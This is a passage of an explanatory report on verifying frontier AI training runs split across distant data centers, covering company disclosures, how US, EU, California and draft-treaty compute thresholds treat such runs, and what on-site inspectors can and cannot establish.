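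The test is limited evidence about frontier training. Nvidia reported the speed, but not how long the divided run lasted or how much bandwidth it used. The 3,072 GPUs are about 3% of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example. Nvidia also benefits from a good result because it sells the chips, networking equipment and software platform. But because the method is ordinary synchronous training, the model's quality is less uncertain than whether a much larger system could keep running for months.

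Li and colleagues at Meta tested longer links without moving the chips apart, by placing spools of fiber up to 500 km long between clusters of H100s. They also disconnected some of the links to test the effect of scarce bandwidth between buildings. They combined these experiments with simulations of a 100,000-GPU job, and used the results to build a program that chooses the fastest way to divide a given model. In the best case, the program's choice was about 65% faster than Meta's production configuration.

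Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many blocks of parameters, called experts. With data parallelism, the chips still have to exchange updates for all the experts, so the exchange grows with their number. Li and colleagues found that as this exchange grows, pipeline parallelism between buildings can become better than data parallelism, which is usually the only kind developers use between sites. In that case, an inspector in one building might find a fragment of the model that couldn't produce any text without the layers in another.

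Li and colleagues also limited themselves to "lossless" ways of reducing traffic, to avoid disturbing the work of the teams that tune and debug Meta's models. This appears to rule out DiLoCo and similar methods, which change how a model learns. So at least at Meta, engineers planning for longer distances were still trying to make synchronous training work.

Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo covered more locations than Nvidia's test but used a much smaller model. Both tests used far fewer chips than a frontier training run.

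### Microsoft's linked sites

Microsoft has made the boldest public claims about long-distance training. Its Fairwater data centers each hold hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs, which can work as one cluster. The site near Atlanta began operating in October 2025. The following month, Microsoft announced that it had linked Atlanta to the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, to create an "AI superfactory". The two sites are roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, according to GeekWire. The link is part of the AI WAN, Microsoft's dedicated long-distance fiber network between AI data centers.

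Microsoft presents these sites to customers as one machine. In its post *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft's Alistair Speirs says that training no longer happens at a single site, and that "it's a network of sites supporting that one job". In the same post, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, describes training by synchronous data parallelism.

However, Russinovich also says that companies will need to train across several regions and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet", because nobody else has reached Microsoft's scale. That sounds more like preparation for future runs than a report on a finished one. Neither of Microsoft's two long posts about the Atlanta opening names a model that Microsoft or a customer had trained across Atlanta and Wisconsin. The posts name OpenAI and Microsoft's AI Superintelligence Team as users of the network,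 but don't identify which sites either one used for a particular run.

The dates make an early joint run even less likely. Microsoft presented the linked superfactory in November 2025, but it did not bring equipment online at the first Wisconsin facility until April 2026, and it announced on June 23 that the facility was fully operational (Microsoft, 2026). Atlanta could have worked with other sites in the meantime, since Microsoft had also connected it to older AI supercomputers. The physical link between the two Fairwater sites was in place by June 2026, according to the Russian trade report *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине* (ServerNews).

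A network like this also has uses that don't require sending gradients between sites at every step. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* describes moving different kinds of work between sites to keep the company's GPUs busy, such as pre-training, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data. For instance, Wisconsin could update a model while Atlanta produces rollouts for it. Microsoft might reasonably call this one job, but an inspector would find different evidence at each site because the two would be doing different work.

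Microsoft's figures for the network are a weaker guide to its capacity than they seem. The company advertises 120,000 miles of fiber. In one post, it describes all of this fiber as new. In another, it describes the fiber as dedicated to the AI network and says it built some of the network's cables recently and repurposed others it had acquired years ago. If 120,000 miles were the length of the routes, they would go around the Earth almost five times. But telecom companies usually count every strand in a cable separately. If Microsoft did the same, a cable with 144 pairs of fibers would need to be only about 420 miles long to reach the total, which is less than the distance from Wisconsin to Atlanta.

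Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI division, said in a 2025 speech that Lockwood quotes that the AI WAN's bandwidth was up to 400 terabits, presumably per second. In the earlier example, two sites this far apart needed about a third of that, 130 Tbit/s each way, to train a 2-trillion-parameter model synchronously with a 5% delay. It isn't clear whether Guthrie's figure applies to a single route or the whole network, so Microsoft may not have had 130 Tbit/s between these two sites.

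One Fairwater site has hundreds of thousands of GPUs that are newer and faster than H100s. That is more than enough capacity for the $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP run in the earlier example, so Microsoft doesn't need the link to train a frontier model. Linking sites lets it train a larger model, finish sooner, or use whatever capacity is free.

Other companies have described similar plans. A Meta executive quoted in Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* said the company is planning clusters with millions of GPUs spanning several regions. Li and colleagues, drawing on their experience with nearby buildings, discuss regions more than 200 km apart as the next step. GeekWire compares Microsoft's approach to Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana, but Rainier is a single site with seven buildings on about 1,200 acres, so inspecting it is a different problem from inspecting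 two campuses five states apart.

### Why companies spread out

Companies most often cite electricity as the reason for training across sites. Microsoft says it had to put its second Fairwater site so far from the first because of where land and power were available. GeekWire adds that using several locations lets the company spread its demand across the grid, so it doesn't depend on the supply in one part of the country. Li and colleagues argue that a single location can't get enough power for the largest synchronous runs they expect, so the distances between Meta's buildings will depend on where the company can find power, grid connections and cooling.

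Patel and colleagues add construction times and permits to the list. A company that wants more chips this year may have to put them wherever a building is ready. Meta, for example, built a cluster across five adjacent data centers. According to Oladimeji, Meta made room for it by emptying data centers that were already serving users and moving thousands of racks of equipment.

Kurian gave space, power and resilience as reasons for dividing Gemini's training. Google doesn't want to lose everything if one location has a problem with its power supply. Resilience is a reason to use several sites even when one would be big enough.

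Microsoft's explanation fits Epoch AI's expectation that companies will link distant campuses only as a last resort. A single campus needs no long-distance network, has fewer things that can break, and has all its staff in one place.

But Epoch AI's argument is about where companies will build, and where they run their jobs matters more for verification. Once a company has paid for two large campuses and the fiber between them, using both for one run costs little extra. Microsoft advertises that it can move work around so that no GPUs sit idle. A company could prefer a single campus every time it builds and still split most of its big runs between campuses.

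Even a single campus can be hard to define. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, an entry in its directory of data centers updated in October 2026, describes a Meta project in New Albany, Ohio, with the capacity of about 536,000 H100s. Epoch AI lists the project as one data center, but the chips sit in a mixture of weatherproof tents, ordinary data center buildings and colocation facilities, where several companies rent space. Inspectors might need permission from several landlords to access the whole site.

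None of the companies gives secrecy as a reason for spreading training across sites. A company that spreads out because it is short of power wants a few very large sites, since each additional site needs its own staff, permits and grid connection. A run split across a few very large sites would be much easier to notice than one split among twenty small towns, but an inspector would still have difficulty working out which of the visible sites were training the same model.

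All of these disclosures were voluntary, and many advertise a product. Google described Gemini's training in a report on the model's capabilities, and Microsoft was trying to attract cloud customers. A developer with less to sell, or a government program, would have little reason to publish anything similar. If xAI or a Chinese operator has disclosed less about its training than Google has, that isn't evidence that it trains each model at a single site.

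The table lists the cases above that concern a named model, a demonstration or an operating network. "Not given" means the company's statement about the run doesn't include a distance.

| Who | When | What the company disclosed | Distance | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | December 2023 | Synchronous training of Gemini Ultra in multiple data centers and, according to Kurian, at multiple sites | Not given | Named model |
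| Google | 2025 | Training of Gemini 2.5 in multiple data centers | Not given; nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI | Named model |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Training of GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster | Not given | Named model, but a cluster need not be a separate site |
| Meta | May 2026 | Training of Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings | Not given; under 17 km of fiber, judging by the delay | Named model, possibly at one site |
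| Nvidia | With software version 25.02 | Synchronous training of a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs in two cities | About 1,000 km | Demonstration |
| Google | April 2026 | Decoupled DiLoCo training of a 12-billion-parameter model | Four regions of the United States | Demonstration |
| Meta | May 2026 | Tests on H100 clusters joined by spools of fiber | Up to 500 km, simulated | Demonstration |
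| Microsoft | November 2025 to June 2026 | AI WAN link between the Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin | About 1,130 km | Network; no model named |

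## Whether rules count a building, a network or a run

Suppose a company trains one model at two distant campuses that hold 60,000 H100s each. At 40% utilization, 30 days of training takes about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, half of it at each campus. Whether a rule on large AI training applies to this run depends on what the rule measures. Some rules count the chips in one data center or on one network, while others count the computation that goes into one model.

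### Counting the machines in one data center

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) directed the US Commerce Department to collect reports from companies with very large computing clusters and from developers of powerful models. Commerce was supposed to write the technical definitions, and the order supplied an interim definition for clusters until it did. A cluster counted if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s, and could in theory perform $10^{20}$ operations per second for training AI.

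At 16-bit precision, about 101,000 H100s can perform $10^{20}$ operations per second. Each campus in the example has roughly 60% of that number, so neither would have counted as a large cluster, although together they exceed the threshold by almost a fifth. The order didn't specify a precision, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits, so a cautious company might have reported each campus anyway.

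Each of Microsoft's two Fairwater sites is probably big enough to have counted on its own. The order required owners to report each cluster's location and computing power, but not whether a fiber link allowed two clusters to train one model.

The phrase "single datacenter" could have been hard to apply even on one campus. The Meta cluster described earlier had 129,000 H100s in five adjacent data centers. If Meta divided the chips evenly, each data center had about a quarter of the capacity needed to meet the order's threshold, even though the whole cluster was well over it. Commerce might have insisted on treating the five as a single data center, but the order didn't define the term.

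The order had a separate rule for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This rule had no condition about location, so the company in the example would have had to report its model.

For foreign customers of American cloud companies, however, the order combined the two tests. It directed Commerce to write regulations requiring cloud providers to report when a foreign customer trained a model that could help with cyberattacks. The interim definition covered only models that required more than $10^{26}$ operations and were trained on a cluster in a single data center with the capacity described above. Read literally, it would have left out a foreign customer who rented both campuses for the example run, because neither campus was a large enough cluster.

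### Removing the building from the definition

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce responsible for the reports, proposed its own definitions in the Federal Register, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The proposal no longer required the machines to be in one data center. It defined a cluster as any group of machines "transitively connected by data center networking" at more than 300 Gbit/s, with a theoretical peak above $10^{20}$ operations per second.

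"Transitively" means that a chain of connections is enough. If machine A has a fast link to machine B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct link. Two campuses could therefore form one cluster if a single fast link joined their networks. The 130 Tbit/s link in the earlier synchronous example would be more than 400 times as fast as the rule required.

But the bureau didn't define "data center networking". If the term covers a long-distance link between data centers, the example company has one cluster of $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations per second and has to report it. If it covers only the network inside a data center, the company still has two clusters below the threshold, so the new wording changes very little. The company could also avoid the question by using a slower link, since DiLoCo needed only 64 Gbit/s on average in the earlier example.

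The same proposal would have required companies to report any training run of more than $10^{26}$ operations, wherever the chips were. Quarterly reports would have covered plans for the next six months. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds at the time. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, four months after the bureau published the proposal.

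A rule about clusters is useful to inspectors because it applies to a place where they can count chips, even before training starts. A rule about runs doesn't identify a place to inspect, but a developer can't escape it by moving half of the work to another state.

### Counting the computation in a model

The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP as posing systemic risk (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Their developers must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The example model is 12 times over the threshold, and dividing the work between campuses makes no difference because the threshold applies to the total computation used in training.

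California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses a threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by treating pre-training and reinforcement learning as separate runs, or by doing them at different sites.

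The law also applies to a developer who has started training and intends to use that much computing power. A company one week into the example run would already be a frontier developer, although its chips would have performed less than a third of the $10^{26}$ operations.

RL across sites raises the harder question of whether the total includes the computation spent on rollouts. SB 53 lists reinforcement learning but not rollouts. The natural reading is that rollouts count, since they are a large part of the work of RL. If they didn't, and Atlanta produced rollouts while Wisconsin updated the model, none of Atlanta's computation would count toward the total.

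Splitting a run between companies might also be a better way to avoid the law than splitting it between sites. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. If two unrelated companies each contributed $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations to one model, the model would be over the threshold, but each company could argue that it had not used enough computing power itself. A court might well reject that argument. The law counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a frontier developer is "large" (more than $500 million a year), but it has no similar provision for computing power.

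New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, applies to large developers of frontier models. When both were still proposals, the New York bill also had a dollar threshold and California's did not, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. If a dollar threshold measures the cost of training, splitting a run across sites doesn't avoid it either, because the cost is totaled over the whole run.

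These totals are weak evidence because they come from the developer. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, and that none of them has an independent technical way to verify those figures. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that one can't tell whether a reported total is complete without knowing which chips took part. If the example company left out its second campus, it would report $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. An inspector at the first campus would find that the number of chips and the days they ran matched that total, so the false total would look correct.

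Renting chips makes it easier to avoid oversight by dividing a run into smaller workloads at several cloud providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this "compute structuring". Each provider's records would show only its own share of the run.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify them.

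### Counting the chips that a network joins

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers warn that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that limits both training runs and clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and requiring approval for runs above $10^{22}$. The 100,000-chip site from the earlier example could complete a $10^{24}$ FLOP run in about seven hours, so occasional visits would be of little use. The draft would instead give inspectors continuing access to the chips.

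The draft would require countries to declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it in a monitored facility. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. A hundred such groups working together could reach it in 18 days if they lost no efficiency, so the draft has to count linked groups as one cluster.

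Under the draft, chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together". Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary people would be unlikely to break the rule by accident.

The network conditions hardly matter for the two campuses in the example, because each has thousands of times more chips than the limit and inspectors would monitor both regardless. The conditions are meant to catch groups of chips that would otherwise be too small to declare. The draft also forbids countries from breaking up clusters to avoid the definition.

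### Why joint work is hard to prove

The clause about performing workloads together applies at any connection speed, so it would cover Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test, which needed only 2 to 5 Gbit/s. But an inspector can check a connection's speed at one site, while checking for joint work also requires knowing what other sites are doing.

Suppose an inspector finds 12 H100s and a 10 Gbit/s connection in an office, both within the limits. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so these chips could hold a model with 60 billion parameters. Sending a full set of 16-bit updates would take about a minute and a half. INTELLECT-1, a model that a startup trained over the internet, synchronized once every 38 minutes, according to Kryś and colleagues. On that schedule, the updates would occupy the office's connection about 4% of the time.

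To prove that the office was part of a larger cluster, the inspector would have to show that it was exchanging model updates rather than backups or customer data, and find enough other chips doing the same work to bring the total above 16. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the original draft already banned this kind of training but the ban was hard to enforce. Someone could secretly gather thousands of chips in small groups and, if inspectors found one group, deny that it was part of anything prohibited.

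The clause may also be too broad, since it isn't limited to training. A company might serve customers from ten small groups of chips, with software that sends each request to whichever group is free. Those chips are arguably performing workloads together, though they aren't training anything.

### The memory limit

In April 2026, MIRI amended the definition so that a group of chips also counts as a cluster if it has more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), the amount in 16 H100s. Since each site normally holds a full copy of the model, limiting a site's memory limits the size of the model it can help train.

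Under the original definition, an evader could choose chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Nvidia's older A100 has about a third of the H100's speed but the same 80 GB of memory. Fifty A100s would have stayed within the limit on computing capacity and had 4,000 GB of memory, enough to train a model with 250 billion parameters by the same rule of thumb. The new limit allows only 16 A100s, enough for about 80 billion parameters. To train the larger model, an evader would have to divide its layers between sites and send intermediate results over the internet. Matching the original computing power would also take about three times as many sites.

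An inspector can check memory at a single site by identifying and counting the chips, without knowing whether they are linked to chips elsewhere. But groups of chips below both limits would still be legal and unmonitored. MIRI based the amendment on a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger training runs that nobody has tried, so it is uncertain how much harder the limit would make evasion. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that a memory limit might be enough. If it weren't, governments could lower the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, but they would then have to track many more chips in more intrusive ways.

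### The definitions compared

| Rule | Unit counted | Threshold | Effect of splitting a run between sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | Machines in a single data center, connected at over 100 Gbit/s | $10^{20}$ operations per second | Each site can fall below the threshold |
| Executive Order 14110, models (revoked) | Model | $10^{26}$ operations; $10^{23}$ for mainly biological data | None |
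| Executive Order 14110, foreign cloud customers (revoked) | Model and the single-site cluster used to train it | Both $10^{26}$ operations and $10^{20}$ per second | The run can escape, whatever its total |
| Commerce proposal, clusters | Machines connected by data center networking of over 300 Gbit/s | $10^{20}$ operations per second | Unclear, because "data center networking" has no definition |
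| Commerce proposal, runs | Training run | $10^{26}$ operations | None |
| EU AI Act, in Ansari's summary | Model | $10^{25}$ FLOP | None |
| California's SB 53 | Model, including later training | $10^{26}$ operations | None between sites; arguable between companies |
| New York's RAISE Act, as proposed | Frontier models of large developers | Included a threshold in dollars | None, if the threshold measures total training cost |
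| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, clusters | Chips in one place, linked at over 25 Gbit/s, or working together | Capacity of 16 H100s or, since April 2026, 1,280 GB of memory | Linked sites count as one, but joint work over slow links is hard to prove |
| Draft treaty, runs | Training run | Approval above $10^{22}$ FLOP; ban above $10^{24}$ | None |

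## What an inspector can and cannot establish at one site

Most of the rules above count all the computation in a run, but an inspector visits one site at a time. How much a visit can establish depends on the question: whether training is happening at the site, whether it belongs to a larger run, how large the whole run is, or whether no frontier run is under way anywhere. An inspector can prove from one site that a run exists, because each site normally holds a full copy of the model. But the inspector can only put a limit on how much that site contributed to the run, and finding nothing there doesn't rule out a run at other sites.

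What an inspector can establish also depends on access. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors compare chip identifiers with a declared inventory, add up the site's computing power, look for signs of tampering, and read the chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs. Counting chips takes little more than a list and a walk through the halls. Reading training records or opening a saved model could expose a developer's most valuable secrets, so inspectors may get only limited access to those records and models.

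### Is training happening here?

An inspector with good access could examine several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and serial numbers | The most computing the site could do | What the chips are doing |
| Power and cooling | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Which job they are working on |
| Job records | What the operator claims each group of chips did | Whether the records are true and complete |
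| Stored copies of a model | That someone trained the model, and how big it is | Where and when the training took place |
| Network equipment | How fast the site could exchange updates | Whether it does, and with whom |

The chip count is a maximum only if the inspector has seen the whole site. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the floor plans of nuclear facilities during and after construction, sometimes with equipment that can detect changes to a room or nearby underground rooms.

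A chip that draws no power can't contribute to a training run, as Scher and Thiergart point out, so if a whole site is off, an inspector can rule out training there with a power meter. But most sites will be busy, and chips that serve users can look much like chips that train models.

Stored copies of the model are better evidence of training. A company that only serves a finished model has little use for a series of slightly different versions of it, or for the optimizer's working data. If the inspector finds both, someone has been training, though perhaps at another site that uses this one for backups. Finding neither does little to rule out training, since Google's Gemini team kept its spare copies in the chips' memory instead of regularly saving them to disk.

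Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to get much firmer proof from a few chips. The firmware (built-in control software) on each chip would take snapshots, at random times, of the part of the model in the chip's memory. It would also keep a hash of each snapshot, a short code that in practice matches only that data. An inspection would then work as follows:

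1. The inspector picks chips at random from a list and confirms their serial numbers.
2. The inspector reads the hashes and checks the chips for tampering.
3. The developer supplies a record of the training that produced each snapshot, including the data and settings.
4. Both sides check, without repeating the whole run, that this training would have produced the snapshot.

The number of chips to inspect is surprisingly small. Suppose a fraction $x$ of a site's chips worked on the run, and each chip took an average of $f$ snapshots a day for $T$ days. A randomly chosen chip then has a chance of $x(1-e^{-fT})$ of holding a snapshot from the run. To find at least one with probability $p$, the inspector needs a sample of

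$$s \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left(1 - x(1-e^{-fT})\right)}$$

A simplified version of Shavit's formula gives the number of chips an inspector must sample to detect a run that lasts as long as the period between inspections. With Shavit's figures of one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, a 30-day period and a 90% chance of finding a snapshot from the run, the inspector must sample 24 chips if the run used a tenth of the site's chips, and 242 if it used a hundredth. These numbers are almost the same for a site with 50,000 chips as for one with 500,000.

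Under Shavit's proposal, an inspector could prove in a short visit that a training run took place, even after the work had moved elsewhere. But many of the chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The same kinds of chips also do other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, which Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish from training. Until someone finds one, operators would have to exempt some chips from logging, and a developer who wanted to hide a run would use those chips.

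### Does the work belong to a larger run?

Every site in a data-parallel run holds the whole model, so an inspector could find and test it even at a site that did only a twentieth of the training computation. If the run uses pipeline parallelism between sites, the inspector might find only some of the model's layers at one site.

The training software's settings might reveal the other sites, though finding the model doesn't. If the settings give a batch of 60 million tokens but the site's chips process only 30 million per step, other chips must be processing the rest.

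An inspector could run a stronger test on the model itself by taking two successive saved copies and re-running the training between them, using only the data that the site processed. The result should match the second copy, apart from small differences caused by the hardware, if the site worked alone, and differ noticeably if the software averaged in gradients from elsewhere. Shavit, and separately Scher and Thiergart, propose re-running work to check a developer's records. Using this method to detect a partner site extends their idea and would need practical testing.

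A developer might respond that the site had processed more data than the inspector thought. But extra data takes extra computing, so the inspector could check whether the site had enough chips to process it in the time available.

A match between the re-run and the second copy wouldn't prove that the site worked alone. If both copies were saved between one DiLoCo synchronization and the next, the re-run would match even if twenty sites were taking part. In Google's decoupled version, a site might exchange updates only with the syncer and have no record of the other sites. Sites can also train the model at different times. If one campus trained a model in March and sent it to another to continue in April, an inspector at the second campus in May would see what looked like ordinary training at a single site.

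### How large is the whole run?

The total computing in a run is the sum of what happened at this site and what happened everywhere else:

$$F_{\text{total}} = F_{\text{site}} + F_{\text{elsewhere}}$$

An inspector who knows which chips worked on the job, and for how long, can estimate the computation done at the site, $F_{\text{site}}$. The inspector knows only that the computation done elsewhere, $F_{\text{elsewhere}}$, isn't negative, so the site gives a minimum for the whole run but no maximum. The inspector can therefore prove that the run broke a legal cap if $F_{\text{site}}$ alone exceeds it, but can't prove that the run stayed within the cap.

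In the earlier example of two campuses with 60,000 H100s each, an inspector at either one would find only about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, half of the run. Files at one campus might reveal the total. Suppose the model has 2 trillion parameters, the batch size is 60 million tokens, and a counter in the saved training state shows 172,000 steps. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, training has taken about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, twice what this campus could have done in a month. The rest must have come from another site or an earlier period. But a developer who planned to cheat could reset the counter, since it is just a number in a file.

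The inspector could also test whether the model is better than the site's computing can explain, but this test is unlikely to detect a difference as small as a factor of two. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that seems to have used twice the declared computing might instead come from a developer whose methods are seven or eight months ahead.

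Shavit's method comes closer to establishing the total computing used in a run, because the developer has to supply a training record that leads to the snapshot on the chip, and that record would cover every site. But a snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped before reaching the threshold. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least twice the threshold, and suggests halving the threshold to compensate.

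A run can be hard to measure even when all of it takes place at one site, because modern sites are so large. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt system would perform $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in about 100 days. With the same chips and utilization, 100 megawatts would give

$$5 \times 10^{28} \times \frac{100\ \text{MW}}{10{,}000\ \text{MW}} = 5 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

in the same time. The scaling is simple arithmetic on Epoch AI's figures, not an estimate that Epoch AI published. It matches the size that Epoch AI's figures imply for xAI's Grok 4, which it called the largest training run to date in October 2025. At that time, xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis had 350 megawatts, and the company planned to expand it to 1.5 gigawatts. A run the size of Grok 4's would need less than a third of the original site, or a fifteenth of the expanded one.

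This gets worse if a cap stays fixed while sites grow. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a collection of research and data on large AI facilities, reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On a 1-gigawatt campus, the 100-megawatt run would use a tenth of the power. If the rest served customers whose demand rose and fell by a similar amount each day, the campus's total power use probably wouldn't reveal the run. Site-by-site verification can therefore fail even without long-distance training.

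### Is no frontier run under way anywhere?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if inspectors can verify nearly all the significant work at a data center, they can also conclude that no significant rule-breaking work took place there. This conclusion doesn't extend to any other data center.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared work into two tasks. The first is to account for how operators use the known AI data centers. The second is to establish that nobody has hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used to break the rules. An inspection that finds no violations at one site completes a small part of the first task and none of the second.

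In September 2026, Epoch AI's database of known sites covered 86, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. If inspectors visited all 86 and found nothing, more than half of the world's total would still be unexamined.

Inspectors who can't go everywhere can choose sites at random. As an illustration, suppose a developer has 20 sites and inspectors visit three of them while a prohibited run is under way. If $k$ sites are taking part, the chance of reaching at least one is

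$$P = 1 - \binom{20-k}{3} \Big/ \binom{20}{3}$$

The table gives the results of this calculation, assuming that the sites share the work equally.

| Sites taking part | Chance that three visits reach at least one | Share of the run at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 100% |
| 2 | 28% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |
| 20 | 100% | 5% |

Spreading a training run across more sites makes inspectors more likely to visit a participating site, but each visit reveals less of the run. Inspectors who visit three of 20 sites reach 15% of the run on average, however the developer divides it. If the developer uses only one site, there is a 15% chance that inspectors will visit it and have access to the whole run. A developer who uses all 20 is certain to be inspected at three participating sites, and relies on the inspectors not recognizing what they find.

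Whether splitting a run across sites helps the developer depends on how often inspectors recognize a small share of it. Suppose inspectors have a 15% chance of visiting any given site and would always recognize a whole run there. A developer who used one site would then have a 15% chance of being caught. If the developer split the run across five sites, and inspectors had a one-in-five chance of recognizing it at each one they visited, the chance of being caught would still be about 15%. If inspectors recognized it more often than that, splitting the run would increase the developer's risk.

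Inspectors would need many visits to be confident of reaching a training run. If the run uses one of 20 sites, they would have to visit 18 of them to have a 90% chance of reaching it. If it uses five of the 20, seven visits would be enough. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. If inspectors spread that many visits evenly over the year, about five would fall within a 100-day run, giving them a 25% chance of reaching one that used a single site. Epoch AI notes that many training runs now last more than 100 days.

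A training run can also be split across companies. Shavit warns that several chip owners could each contribute a small share of their chips, so an audit of any one owner would probably miss the run. He proposes treating all the world's chips as one pool and sampling from it. For a hypothetical pool of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates that inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting any run of $10^{25}$ FLOP within 30 days of its end. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, this would take around 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. That is manageable, but the estimate assumes that every chip is on the list and has working logs.

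### Work can move between visits

The sampling calculation assumes that a run stays where it is, but a developer could move it when inspectors announce a visit. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 2-trillion-parameter model and its working data take up about 32 terabytes. A 64 Gbit/s link, the slowest in the earlier example of two distant sites, could transfer that in about 67 minutes. With a day's notice, a developer could move the run to another site and give the original chips ordinary customer work before the inspectors arrived.

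Arms-control inspectors also face this problem, and Baker describes how they use short notice and random selection to make it harder for a state to clear away evidence. During some inspections under START I, an earlier nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could patrol the perimeter, stand at the exits, and check departing vehicles. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* describes a more extreme case, in which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left.

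Inspectors can detect missiles leaving a site by watching the gate, because missiles have to leave by road or rail, but an operator can move a training run to another site over a fiber-optic cable. Cameras and seals could show that the chips stayed in place between two visits, but not that they kept doing the same work.

Nuclear inspectors also plan around "detection time", the longest acceptable gap between a diversion of nuclear material and its discovery. According to an IAEA definition quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, inspectors who haven't ruled out secret activities in a country must assume that all the facilities needed to turn the material into weapon parts already exist there. The AI equivalent would be to assume that a developer already has a second site and a working link to it.

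By this standard, occasional visits look very weak. The $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP run needed 100 days at 100 megawatts, but a developer using a whole 1-gigawatt campus could finish it in ten. If inspectors came every 90 days, the developer could complete nine such runs between visits. Inspectors would need evidence covering the whole interval, such as chip logs or a continuous record of power use. Nuclear inspectors call this unbroken chain of evidence "continuity of knowledge". Georgia Tech describes how the world lost it in North Korea after the government expelled IAEA inspectors in 2009.

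Another response is to inspect several sites at once. If teams arrive at all 20 sites in the same hour, the developer can't move the run between them to avoid inspection. The teams can add up the computation running at each site at that moment and look for jobs that use the same model. They can also compare serial numbers to check that no chip appears in two inventories.

The weakness of simultaneous visits is that the developer can pause the run at every site. A two-day pause would delay a 100-day run by only 2%. The pause might leave a trace, such as a drop in power use at several sites just after the inspectors gave notice, but the developer could hide that by giving the chips other work. Simultaneous visits would therefore work best with almost no notice, or with chip logs that cover the period before the visit. They would still miss any sites the developer hadn't declared. Sending twenty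 teams at once would also be expensive, so a government might do this only when it had a particular reason for suspicion.

### What the main proposals ask of inspections

The main proposals don't rely on a single visit to show that no frontier run is under way, but they differ in what they would add to one.

Wasil and colleagues combine site visits with several other methods, so that each can make up for the others' weaknesses. They would inspect AI developers as well as data centers, using interviews, code reviews and audits of training records. Inspecting developers helps when a training run is divided among sites, because the staff and documents at a company's offices may cover all of them. But they note that a state could do the work in an organization that isn't registered as an AI developer.

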